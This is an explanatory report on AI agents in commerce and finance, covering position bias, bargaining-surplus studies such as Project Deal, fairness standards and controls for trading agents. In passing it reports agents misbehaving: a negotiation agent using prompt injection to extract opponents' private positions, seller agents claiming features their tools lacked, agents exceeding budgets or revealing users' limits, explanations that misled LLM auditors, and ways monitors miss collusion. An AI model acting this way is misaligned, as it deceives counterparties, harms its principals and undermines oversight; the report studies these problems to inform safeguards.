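In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Allouah and colleagues found that agents had improved on tasks with one clearly best product but still showed strong position effects, which changed between versions of a model. A later poster from the same group, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It reports the same pattern, in which position effects vary by model and agents penalize sponsored products and strongly favor endorsed ones.

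Later studies suggest that position matters less to larger models. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, each presented in two orders. Five small open models took the first hotel 88–100% of the time whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though some still leaned towards the first or last option. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found the bias more severe in models below 32 billion parameters and much weaker when models reasoned at length. In the catalogue experiment of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, most LLMs showed less position bias than people did.

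Models without position bias can still buy different things. On Kireyev's two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini paid $393. Neither average is wrong in itself, since some travellers prefer better hotels, but when a principal hasn't stated a preference, the model's preference determines the choice.

The bias can also return when listings stop being informative. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose among ten real data tools by their descriptions. Seller agents, instructed only to get their tool selected more often, rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. With four of the five seller models, the descriptions stayed distinct, and buyers took the first tool on the list 8–25% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another and claimed features their tools lacked.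 Buyers then took the first tool 61–79% of the time, and their success rate on questions about Amazon products fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random.

This result explains why a test with clearly different products may miss the problem. Picking the first of several similar descriptions is harmless if the products are also similar, but some of the tools here could answer almost nothing.

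Sales claims and the website an item comes from also still influence agents' choices. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that position barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in shopping tasks, while claims of high sales lowered the accuracy of all the models it tested by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Song and colleagues found that 12 models favoured some websites over others even when the items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. All 12 favoured Walmart, and ten favoured Booking.com. They also tested pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer. When the agent chose only one item, it typically chose the worse one 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, compared with 2% of the time if the sites were reversed.

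None of these studies repeats the test of whether agents favor the first seller to reply. The closest evidence on a newer model comes from *CAVEAT* (2026), where agents shop on sites designed to steer them. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on the hardest tasks, the agent stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product, although the best one was further down. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* finds that current frontier models usually complete negotiations but often get less for their users than they could. Agents probably still stop too early, but the size of the first-reply advantage in current models is unknown.

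### Remedies and what they cost

Telling agents to ignore position is the easiest remedy, but it had little effect in ACES. Instructing them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements, though some position bias remained.

The platform can address the advantage of fast replies more directly by making agents wait, collecting proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. This adds delay, gives the model more to read and risks letting an offer expire. How long to wait depends on how much another offer is likely to save. If prices are spread evenly between £120 and £160 and arrive in random order, the expected lowest price among n offers is £120 + £40 ÷ (n + 1).

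| Offers received | Expected lowest price | Saving from the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £140.00 | – |
| 2 | £133.33 | £6.67 |
| 3 | £130.00 | £3.33 |
| 5 | £126.67 | £1.33 |
| 10 | £123.64 | £0.36 |

If each further offer costs 50p in delay and computing, the agent should wait for eight offers. If it takes the first, the buyer saves £3.50 in waiting costs but pays about £15.56 more in price. This calculation assumes that early offers are no worse than late ones. *CAVEAT* likewise argues that stopping early in a list of search results is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample, but that whoever controls the order can exploit early stopping.

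Shuffling the order helps sellers more than buyers. Suppose the platform delivers both hotels' proposals together in random order, and 90 of the 100 agents still take whichever is on top. Hotel B now sells 55 rooms instead of 10, but travellers pay £139 on average, still £9 more than necessary. Shuffling search results also discards a useful ranking, so a platform might shuffle only the listings that match the request about equally well.

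A better check is to ask the agent twice, reversing the order of the proposals the second time. This doubles the computation needed for the decision. If the answers differ, the agent can compare the proposals again or ask its principal. Where the customer's wishes are as simple as in Microsoft's simulation, ordinary code can wait for all the proposals and then choose the cheapest one that meets every requirement.

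Hiding website names or supplying missing information about the items weakened the preferences that Song and colleagues found. But a buyer can learn something real about refunds or fraud from a site's name, so a platform that hides names would have to provide that information in another form. To counter inflated descriptions, Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool actually returns. A new seller has no record, so the platform would need to test its product or give it some trial sales.

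Some of these remedies conflict with how platforms earn money. In ACES, the "Sponsored" label made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to choose a product, by about as much as an 8% price rise would, while moving the product up to the first row was enough to offset a doubling of its price. Paying for a high position was therefore still worthwhile, and a platform that sells such positions has little reason to make agents ignore them.

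### When a fast seller deserves the sale

Speed is a legitimate reason to choose a seller when the principal benefits from it. A person with a burst pipe may pay more for a plumber who can come within the hour, and a buyer of concert tickets may lose them by waiting. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) treats delivery time as a legitimate factor, alongside price and ratings, in choosing among Amazon sellers, and finds that models weigh these factors very differently.

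A tester can also check whether a buying agent favors sellers whose software replies faster. A difference of a few seconds between two programs is almost no evidence of when a plumber will arrive, although a slow reply from a human plumber may be a sign of poor service. The tester can vary reply time and arrival time independently. For example, one plumber's agent replies in one second and offers a visit in three hours, and another's replies in ten seconds and offers a visit in 30 minutes at the same price. The tester then swaps the reply times and leaves the visits unchanged. An agent acting for someone with a burst pipe should choose the 30-minute visit both times.

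## Measuring what people lose when their agent is the weaker one

A buying agent that accepts the first proposal costs its user money whoever the seller is. When two agents bargain, the loss also depends on the other side's agent, and a skilled one can take most of the gain from a deal that both users consider a success. To measure the loss, a tester needs to know the worst terms each side would accept, and to swap in different agents while keeping everything else the same.

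### The share of surplus

Suppose a seller would accept as little as £40 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to £60. The surplus is then £20. At a price of £55, the seller gets (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 75% of it and the buyer gets 25%.

An agent's share of the surplus is measured only when it reaches a deal, so an agent that walks away from difficult bargains can look better than it is. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the average share by the proportion of mutually beneficial deals that the agent completed. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it reached but completed only 86.4% of those that could have benefited both sides, so its overall score was 21.0%, compared with 46.3% for o3.

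Each side's limit should also reflect what it could get elsewhere. If another shop sells the same lamp for £52, the surplus is only £12, and a buyer who pays £55 has lost £3 by bargaining. For this reason, *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measures each side's gain over its best alternative.

The share an agent should win depends on its user's bargaining position, so an equal split is not always the right comparison. A seller who has to move house on Friday, for example, is in a weaker position than a buyer who can wait. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents' shares with those that game theory predicts when one side is more patient. Buyers who were much more patient than the seller got 70.9% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 90%. Buyers who were much less patient got 40.2%, about three times their predicted share. An agent can therefore win most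 of the surplus for a patient buyer and still serve that buyer badly.

### Why the goods must stay the same

If people with a premium agent sell their things for £30 on average and people with a free one for £20, the first group may own better things. Isolating the agent's effect requires having both agents sell the same item for the same person with the same limits. Each agent should also act as both buyer and seller, because the roles are not equal. When o3 bargained with itself in Bergemann and colleagues' market, where the seller named the first price, sellers took 67.7% of the surplus.

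Bergemann and colleagues paired five models in every combination of buyer and seller, and gave each pair the same 600 listings. The buyer's average share ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. The lamp would sell for £57.68 at the first share and £47.64 at the second. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made large concessions to close the deal. In 200 of the listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so no price could suit both. GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of those listings.

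All five models are more than a year old, but newer ones also differ. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated shop, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range with suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, so counting only deals would have hidden the difference.

### Project Deal

The best evidence involving real people and goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each to spend in a marketplace run on Slack. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

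Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were carried out, and participants did not know which run it was until they had completed a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person.

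| Comparison | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Very unlikely |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |

These differences are large for a market with a mean price of $20.05 and a median of $12. If the two price effects are additive, an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer gets about $5 more for an item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. In one case, the same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

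The study also shows that average prices can mislead when the goods differ. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the same item, probably because the two sets of deals involved different items. Similarly, sellers who had asked for an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the effect of the instruction was no longer distinguishable from chance.

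Participants did not seem to notice which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. The survey also showed them their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

These rankings are weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. Even if 70% of people truly preferred the Opus result, a sample of 28 would detect that preference only about half the time. People also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone might prefer getting a book they wanted to earning a few extra dollars. Still, the bike's owner could not have known from the $38 deal alone that $65 was possible.

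The volunteers worked for the company that makes both models and traded cheap items with colleagues. Strangers with more money at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap, or they might watch their agents more closely.

### Small percentages and large losses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers measured the effect of a weak agent using 39 cases in which every pairing below reached a deal.

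The last column is a worked example that assumes the seller's cost is 80% of the retail price and the buyer would pay the full retail price.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Buyer's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | 87% |
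| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | 56% |

Zhu and colleagues report that buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more than they would have with DeepSeek-R1. For the £20,000 car in this example, the buyer's gain falls from £1,222 to £598 when GPT-3.5 does the bargaining. Zhu and colleagues also report that a seller using GPT-3.5 earns 14% less, but that figure is the fall in price. Because the seller's costs stay the same, profit in this example falls by 81%, from £2,778 to £530.

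Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above the budget 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3% and DeepSeek-R1 1.7%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on buyers with less to spend. Sellers' agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. A payment token capped at the budget, like the one in the hotel example, would stop a buyer's agent from overspending.

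A cap would not stop an agent from wasting money within the budget. When buyers had 120% of the retail price to spend, some of their agents paid more than the listed price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction to do so only if necessary.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets won smaller discounts, by up to nearly 9 percentage points. The budget limit itself explains part of this, because a buyer with £18,000 cannot agree to pay £19,000. Comparing budgets of £20,000 and £24,000 for a £20,000 car would better test whether extra money makes an agent bargain less.

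### Skill at instructing an agent

People who use the same model can still get different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could get one elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, earned a bonus for a larger share and could test their instructions as often as they liked.

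Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. The researchers call a person's ability to get an agent to pursue their goals "machine fluency". Better models made little difference in their experiment.

This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the model mattered and aggressive instructions did not. But Claude interviewed everyone there in the same way, and Anthropic built the agents' instructions from the answers, which may have evened out differences in skill. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies themselves. A tester could settle this by running each person's own instructions and a standard set on both a strong and a weak model.

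Entrants in a competition run by MIT researchers also wrote instructions for their agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, including reaching deals, while dominant agents were especially good at taking a larger share. One of the agents best at taking value used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their private positions. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which lowered its place in the competition.

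That penalty existed because the organisers counted satisfaction. The agents also met only once, so a cheated opponent could not refuse to deal again. The same tactic would have been profitable in a market that rewards only the price.

### Other ways to end up with a worse deal

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of advantage: whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Their paper is mainly an argument about what could happen, and they say automated negotiation remains largely unmeasured. The table separates the experimental results from the predictions.

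| Route to a worse deal | What experiments have found | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Others pay for more computation | Stronger models often get better prices for the same goods | Richer people will keep a lasting advantage |
| Others have better data | Extra information helps in some bargains and not in others | Large firms' data will make their agents hard to match |
| An agent reveals its user's limit | Some buyers' agents then pay above the list price | How often this will happen to real shoppers |
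| Sellers personalise prices | One seller model takes different shares from different buyer models | Sellers will use personal data to charge individuals more |
| A person has no agent | People labelled human got better offers in one game | Services designed for agents will disadvantage people without one |

Money spent on computation can go toward training an agent as well as running a larger model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), specialized training raised a seller agent's share of the surplus from 19% to 77%. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained model of the same size took 49%, compared with 35% for Kimi K2.6, which is more than 30 times as large. Both trained models had an advantage because they were tested in the kind of market they had practised in. A shop that bargains thousands of times a day could justify the cost of training more easily than someone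 buying one car.

People with more money can also pay for more searches, and an agent that collects more offers can expect to find a lower price. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that adding agents can improve results on complex tasks, but none of that evidence comes from bargaining.

The value of information depends on who can use it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that telling an agent the other side's preferences modestly increased the combined gain but did not reliably help the informed agent. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), fuller disclosure helped whichever side moved first. In bargains limited to two messages, disclosure raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share of the gain from 68.8% to 97.3% when they moved first, and cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when they responded. Requiring both sides to disclose their limits could therefore make outcomes less equal.

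To test for leaks, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives an agent a Honda Civic to sell for $15,000, with a secret minimum of $12,000. A buyer then asks for the lowest price the agent would take. This shows whether the agent reveals the minimum, but not how much the leak costs the seller. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has a design that could measure that cost, because it varies whether both agents, one or neither knows the other's limit. If the Civic sold for an average of $13,600 when the buyer did not know the minimum and $12,700 when it did, the leak would cost the seller $900. In research cited by *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), LLM opponents often failed to exploit a limit they knew, so leaks may cost more as agents improve.

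A seller can personalise prices without personal data if bargaining reveals what each buyer will pay. Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's high opening price and later concessions as a way of finding this out. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from a copy of itself. At those rates, if the lamp costs the seller £40 and two buyers each value it at £60, the one using Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay £57.68 and the one using o3 would pay £53.54.

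Having no agent is not always a disadvantage. In the game in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.4 to those labelled AI. The gap remained when the label said that a person had delegated the decision to AI. An agent that identifies itself as AI might therefore get a worse offer than its user would.

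### Three standards of fairness

Whether a result is fair depends on the standard, and each standard needs different evidence.

- Equal access means that everyone can use an equally good agent. The tester has to check prices, languages and ease of use, as well as which model people get.
- Equal outcomes for equal cases means that people with the same goods and limits get about the same deal. The tester has to change the agent and keep the case the same.
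- No one worse off means that every person does at least as well as without agents. The tester needs a comparison in which people bargain for themselves, and has to include people who never chose to use an agent.

Project Deal's mixed runs satisfy a weak form of equal access, because everyone had the same chance of getting Opus. They did not produce equal outcomes, since one seller's bike sold for $65 or $38 depending on which model the seller was assigned. Whether they meet the third standard is unknown, because Anthropic did not run a market without agents for comparison. Even $38 may have been an improvement if the owner would otherwise not have sold the bike.

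The third standard is strict because, if a deal would have happened anyway, any change in price helps one side as much as it hurts the other. Agents can leave both sides better off only by arranging new deals, finding better matches or saving time.

Suppose two buyers would each pay £60 for a lamp, and their sellers would each accept £40. When they bargain in person, both pairs settle on £50 and each person spends time worth £4, so everyone gains £6. When agents bargain for them, nobody spends any time, but one buyer pays £47 and the other, whose agent is weaker, pays £53. The first buyer gains £13 and the seller £7, while the second buyer gains £7 and the seller £13. Everyone gains more than they did in person, but one buyer gains almost twice as much as the other from the same opportunity.

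Sharp and colleagues discuss another standard, "universal basic agency", which entitles everyone to a good enough agent, even if others have better ones. Under this standard, the gap between the two buyers would be acceptable if the weaker agent met the minimum. That seems more achievable than identical agents for everyone, but how good an agent needs to be in a bargain depends on the agent it faces, so a minimum set against today's sellers could be too low a year later.

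Equal outcomes for equal cases is the most practical standard for a tester to start with, because a simulation can measure it directly. It should not be the only standard, because a market in which all agents are equally good at keeping prices above the competitive level would pass even though every shopper would be worse off than before.

### Could cheap agents help people who bargain badly?

People already differ in how well they bargain. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced users captured more of the surplus. They also cite agents trained on eBay's past transactions that outperformed people by making bolder opening offers and bargaining for longer. A cheap agent could bargain this way for someone who dislikes haggling or has no time for it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that online platforms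 already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it.

A more expensive model is not always a better negotiator, either. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers using the small Qwen2.5-14B paid only 1.1% more than those using DeepSeek-R1. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, DeepSeek-V3 took 35.1% of the surplus as a buyer and GPT-4.1 took 34.1%, although GPT-4.1 cost about seven times as much per word. But DeepSeek-V3 was the weakest of the five models as a seller, so a model that does well in one role may not do well in the other.

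Sharp and colleagues point to workplace studies in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. They doubt that agents handling a whole task would have the same effect, since the staff in those studies used AI as a tool. The Camry experiment gives mixed support to the idea that agents reduce people's disadvantages. Outcomes were no more equal than when people bargained in person, but some demographic effects reversed, so the people who did badly through agents were not always those who do badly face to face.

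None of these studies shows what happens when someone who negotiates badly also gets a cheap agent. To find out, researchers could recruit people who got low shares in earlier bargains and randomly assign them to negotiate for themselves, use a free agent or use an expensive one. All three groups should bargain over the same goods with the same limits, against both human sellers and strong agents acting for sellers. If the free agent helps only against human sellers, its benefit could disappear once shops adopt their own agents.

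## Setting limits, monitoring live markets and assigning responsibility

Even a well-tested agent will face conditions on a live market that no test covered, so firms and exchanges also need ways to limit what it can do. The table lists five controls in the order they would apply to a trade.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the mandate | Trades the principal never authorised | Bad trades within the limits | Good trades outside the limits |
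| Check before an order is sent | Orders that are too large, mispriced or forbidden | Harm that depends on other firms' orders | Legitimate orders that the check rejects |
| Human approval above a threshold | Large orders that a person recognises as wrong | Small orders, and errors that look reasonable | Delay and staff time |
| The firm's kill switch | Further orders from one agent or firm | Trades already completed | Unfinished trades, and fewer offers for others |
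| The market's circuit breaker | All trading after a sharp fall | Slow falls, and harm that doesn't move prices | People who need to trade cannot |

### Checking an order before it is sent

Suppose an agent manages £100,000 and its mandate allows at most 10%, or £10,000, in any one company. It holds £7,000 of a company's shares and has two unfilled orders to buy another £2,000 each. One order would bring the holding to £9,000, but both would bring it to £11,000. The check therefore has to add up the holding and every unfilled order. It should take the holding from the broker's records, because the agent's own records may be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which tampering with parts of a trading agent, including its record of its holdings, pushed the concentration of its portfolio as high as 99.98% without triggering the usual safeguards.

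Even a correct check runs only when an order arrives. If a £9,500 holding rises in value by 15%, it exceeds 10% of the fund even though the agent has placed no order.

To measure the drawbacks of such checks, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks on a simulated order book. Surveillance software then searched the 1,680 sessions for patterns linked to manipulation. Every alert came from an agent that had traded with itself because its new order matched one of its earlier ones. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions as a market maker without checks or a reminder about conduct. It never did so with the checks on, because they automatically reject such orders.

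The checks also reduced Sonnet's completed trading as a market maker by about 15%. Of the 89 orders they rejected, only 16 would have traded against Sonnet's own orders, and 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the agent could quote. None of the alerts involved quoting at several prices, so the limit caused most of the rejections without preventing any of the behavior that raised alerts. It might still stop a manipulator, so this evidence alone doesn't justify dropping it.

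A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut the number of Sonnet sessions with alerts from 10 to 2 out of 30, with no detectable loss of trading. The same sentence reduced Haiku's trading by about a fifth and had no detectable benefit, because Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway. Firms therefore need to test a reminder on the model they use.

Surveillance after the trade can miss manipulation and flag legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues used search software that found trading patterns able to evade their surveillance rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 test cases, but it flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. If one session in 1,000 is manipulative and the detector wrongly flags 15% of the rest, investigators will face about 150 false alarms for every real case.

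A control also has to be switched on. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that a configuration setting disabled automatic loss limits and profit targets for a group of live agents from 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure. A firm could catch this within a day by regularly submitting a test order that the control should reject.

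### Asking a person to approve

An approval threshold should apply to an agent's daily total as well as to each order. Otherwise, an agent that places only small orders will never need approval. The approver also needs evidence besides the agent's explanation, which could mislead a busy person, just as agents' explanations misled the LLM auditors in the ReguSim study.

A firm can measure how well approval works by mixing known bad orders into the queue on a test system. If the approver rejects 35 of 50, approval stops about 70% of such orders. The firm should also record how many good orders the approver rejects and how long each decision takes. In June 2026, Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. Approval therefore makes most sense for orders that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

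### Stopping one firm or the whole market

A kill switch cannot reverse a completed trade, so its value depends on how soon somebody uses it. In 2012, a faulty program at the US trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or nearly $10 million a minute. Rule 15c3-5, the US rule on brokers' order limits, already required Knight to have effective controls, but it could not ensure that they worked. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted the rule in 2010 and later fined Knight for breaking it. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) mistakenly lists Knight's loss among the failures that led to the rule.

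The firm also has to decide what the switch does with the agent's holdings. If the switch sells them all, it can start a chain of sales like that of the twenty investors. If it only stops trading, it may interrupt the agent between two linked trades. For example, an agent might buy £1 million of shares, intending to sell £1 million of futures next to protect against a fall in the market. If the switch stops it between the two trades and the market falls by 3%, the firm loses £30,000 that the futures would have covered. A sensible default is to cancel open orders, block new ones and let a person decide what to do with the holdings.

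A circuit breaker can halt trading even when no one knows which agent is at fault. In the United States, share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% within a day. But a breaker that responds only to sharp falls isn't triggered when speculators quietly hold back their trading or when a price sinks gradually.

Halts can also do harm. People who need cash cannot sell during a halt, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. It closed them twice in four days, and the authorities suspended it the same week.

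Separate kill switches can have a similar effect if they all trigger at once. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and seven of them stop trading when volatility passes the same threshold. A pension fund that needs to sell 5,000 shares then finds buyers for only 3,000, and the price may fall far enough to stop the other three market makers. This can happen even when every switch works as its owner intended. Varying the thresholds would keep more buyers in the market, as it did in Kohli's simulation of correlated selling.

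Breeden said the Bank of England's simulation work could explore a market-wide safeguard that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. To stop only the agents that run on one faulty model, authorities would need to know which orders came from it. EU order records identify the algorithm behind a decision, but not the LLM it uses.

### Why each firm's controls miss shared harm

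If thirty firms each let an agent hold up to 1% of a company's shares, together the agents can own 30% of the company while every firm stays within its limit. None of the firms knows the total. Ren and colleagues describe the same problem in simulations of lending, where every agent passed its own fairness check but the agents together disadvantaged one group.

Firms with no other connection can also share a supplier. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported, and warns that one faulty update could affect many institutions. A backup supplier helps a firm, but less so if every firm has chosen the same one.

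The rapid movement of deposits that concerns the Financial Policy Committee is another example of shared harm. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning about agents in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Each transfer might be valid and good for the customer, so checking each one separately would reveal no reason to stop it.

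Only an exchange or a regulator can combine records from many firms. In a 2026 review for the FCA's board, *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Sheldon Mills recommends that the regulator build AI-enabled supervision to find patterns that no single firm can detect.

Such supervision will be hard to build. In the ReguSim study, LLM monitors' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points once names no longer revealed each trader's role, and a simpler detector trained on labelled examples did better. Ren and colleagues also cite a pricing experiment in which the model with the most faithful stated reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. A supervisor therefore can't rely on agents' written reasoning to find collusion.

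Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic. They argue that only prevention, not monitoring or circuit breakers, can change the probability of an irreversible system-wide failure. This follows from their assumption that no live control can stop the irreversible step. That may be true of a payment that nobody can recall, but many price falls partly reverse. In Kohli's simulation, limits on agents' daily trading made severe falls smaller.

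### What to record

After a loss, an investigator has to find out what the agent knew, why it acted and who allowed it. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They apply this test to the fictional Nvidia trade described earlier, in which a false headline led an agent to buy shares on day 3 and day 5. The table shows what a full record of the day 5 order would contain.

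| What to record | In the example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The headline, its news feed and its arrival on day 1 | The firm's log, checked against the feed |
| Stored beliefs the agent used | Nvidia's outlook is positive, saved on day 1 | The agent's memory log |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Those in force on day 5 | The firm's log |
| Stated reason and confidence | The upgrade suggests a gain, with 90% confidence | The agent's own account |
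| Intended order and permission | Buy 1,000 shares, within a 3,000-share limit and approved by the head of the desk | The firm's log |
| Completed trade | 800 of the 1,000 shares bought | The broker's confirmation |
| Repeated decision | The same order in most reruns | The reviewer's own test |

Only the stated reason depends on the agent's word. The other records would show that the source feed never carried the headline and that the broker held 2,800 shares when the agent believed there were 3,000.

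In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, frontier models rerun on identical inputs repeated their decision between 50% and 96% of the time. If a model normally repeats its decision 80% of the time, one different answer proves little, but only one match in ten reruns would suggest that the model, its settings or its inputs had changed.

Ren and colleagues consider five elements essential: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model's configuration and any human intervention. None of the studies in the survey records all five, and the most complete record three.

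The law only partly fills this gap. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that allows altered entries to be restored. It is unsettled whether an agent's prompts and memory count as such records. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but algorithmic trading isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

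No regulator prescribes a record format for agents. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) drafts a format for signed records and compares it with EU and US requirements. The April version was valid only until 15 October.

### No trade without a certificate

Records help after a trade, but some researchers want a complete record to be a condition of making it. Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, propose three separate roles:

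1. The agent proposes a trade and submits a plan with its evidence, its calculations and any approvals.
2. A certifier, which may be software or a person, checks the plan against the rules. It issues a certificate, rejects the plan or refers it to someone with more authority.
3. Separate software carries out the trade only if it has a certificate. If events depart from the plan, it stops, reverses the trade or asks for help before taking any irreversible step.

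The certifier that approves an agent's actions does not accept the agent's own claim that it has permission. It also checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually can break a rule together. For example, if a rule allows five queries to a protected database, a sixth breaks it even though it looks the same as the first five. Each certificate must name the version of the rules and the exact action approved. Otherwise, an agent could reuse an old approval after changing the transaction amount.

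The proof required depends on the action. On the paper's six-level scale, an action with no outside effect needs only a log. A regulated or irreversible action needs evidence of permission and risk checks, and one that could affect the whole financial system needs outside review.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues measure a certifier by two kinds of error, approving what the rules forbid and rejecting what they allow. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 trades, of which 50 break a rule. If the certifier approves 5 of those 50 and rejects 100 of the 950 permitted ones, the firm avoids 45 forbidden trades but loses 100 permitted ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much money a typical trade of each kind loses or earns.

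The best evidence for the idea comes from a related design in Ren and colleagues' survey. In a set of test attacks, an agent with direct control accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and one with rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked permission, no unauthorised actions got through, and all eight valid actions did. The test is small, and its designers present the results only as a demonstration of the mechanism.

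Liu Yanglet and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They prove that every certified plan is permissible, but the proof assumes that the certifier never approves a forbidden one, which is the difficult part in practice. *Type-Checked Compliance* proposes writing trading limits in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rejecting any order that lacks a valid proof. For a single spending cap, comparing two numbers gives the same protection. Formal proofs might add more where many rules interact, but they can't correct an inaccurate record of holdings or a badly written rule.

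Another objection is that certifying everything may be infeasible. Liu Yanglet and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with high-stakes actions. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes an agent that attaches to each trade a proof that its decision process matched its declared configuration. Each decision took an average of 4.2 or 5.8 seconds, depending on the type of proof. That is fast enough for an agent that adjusts a portfolio once a day but far too slow for many market makers.

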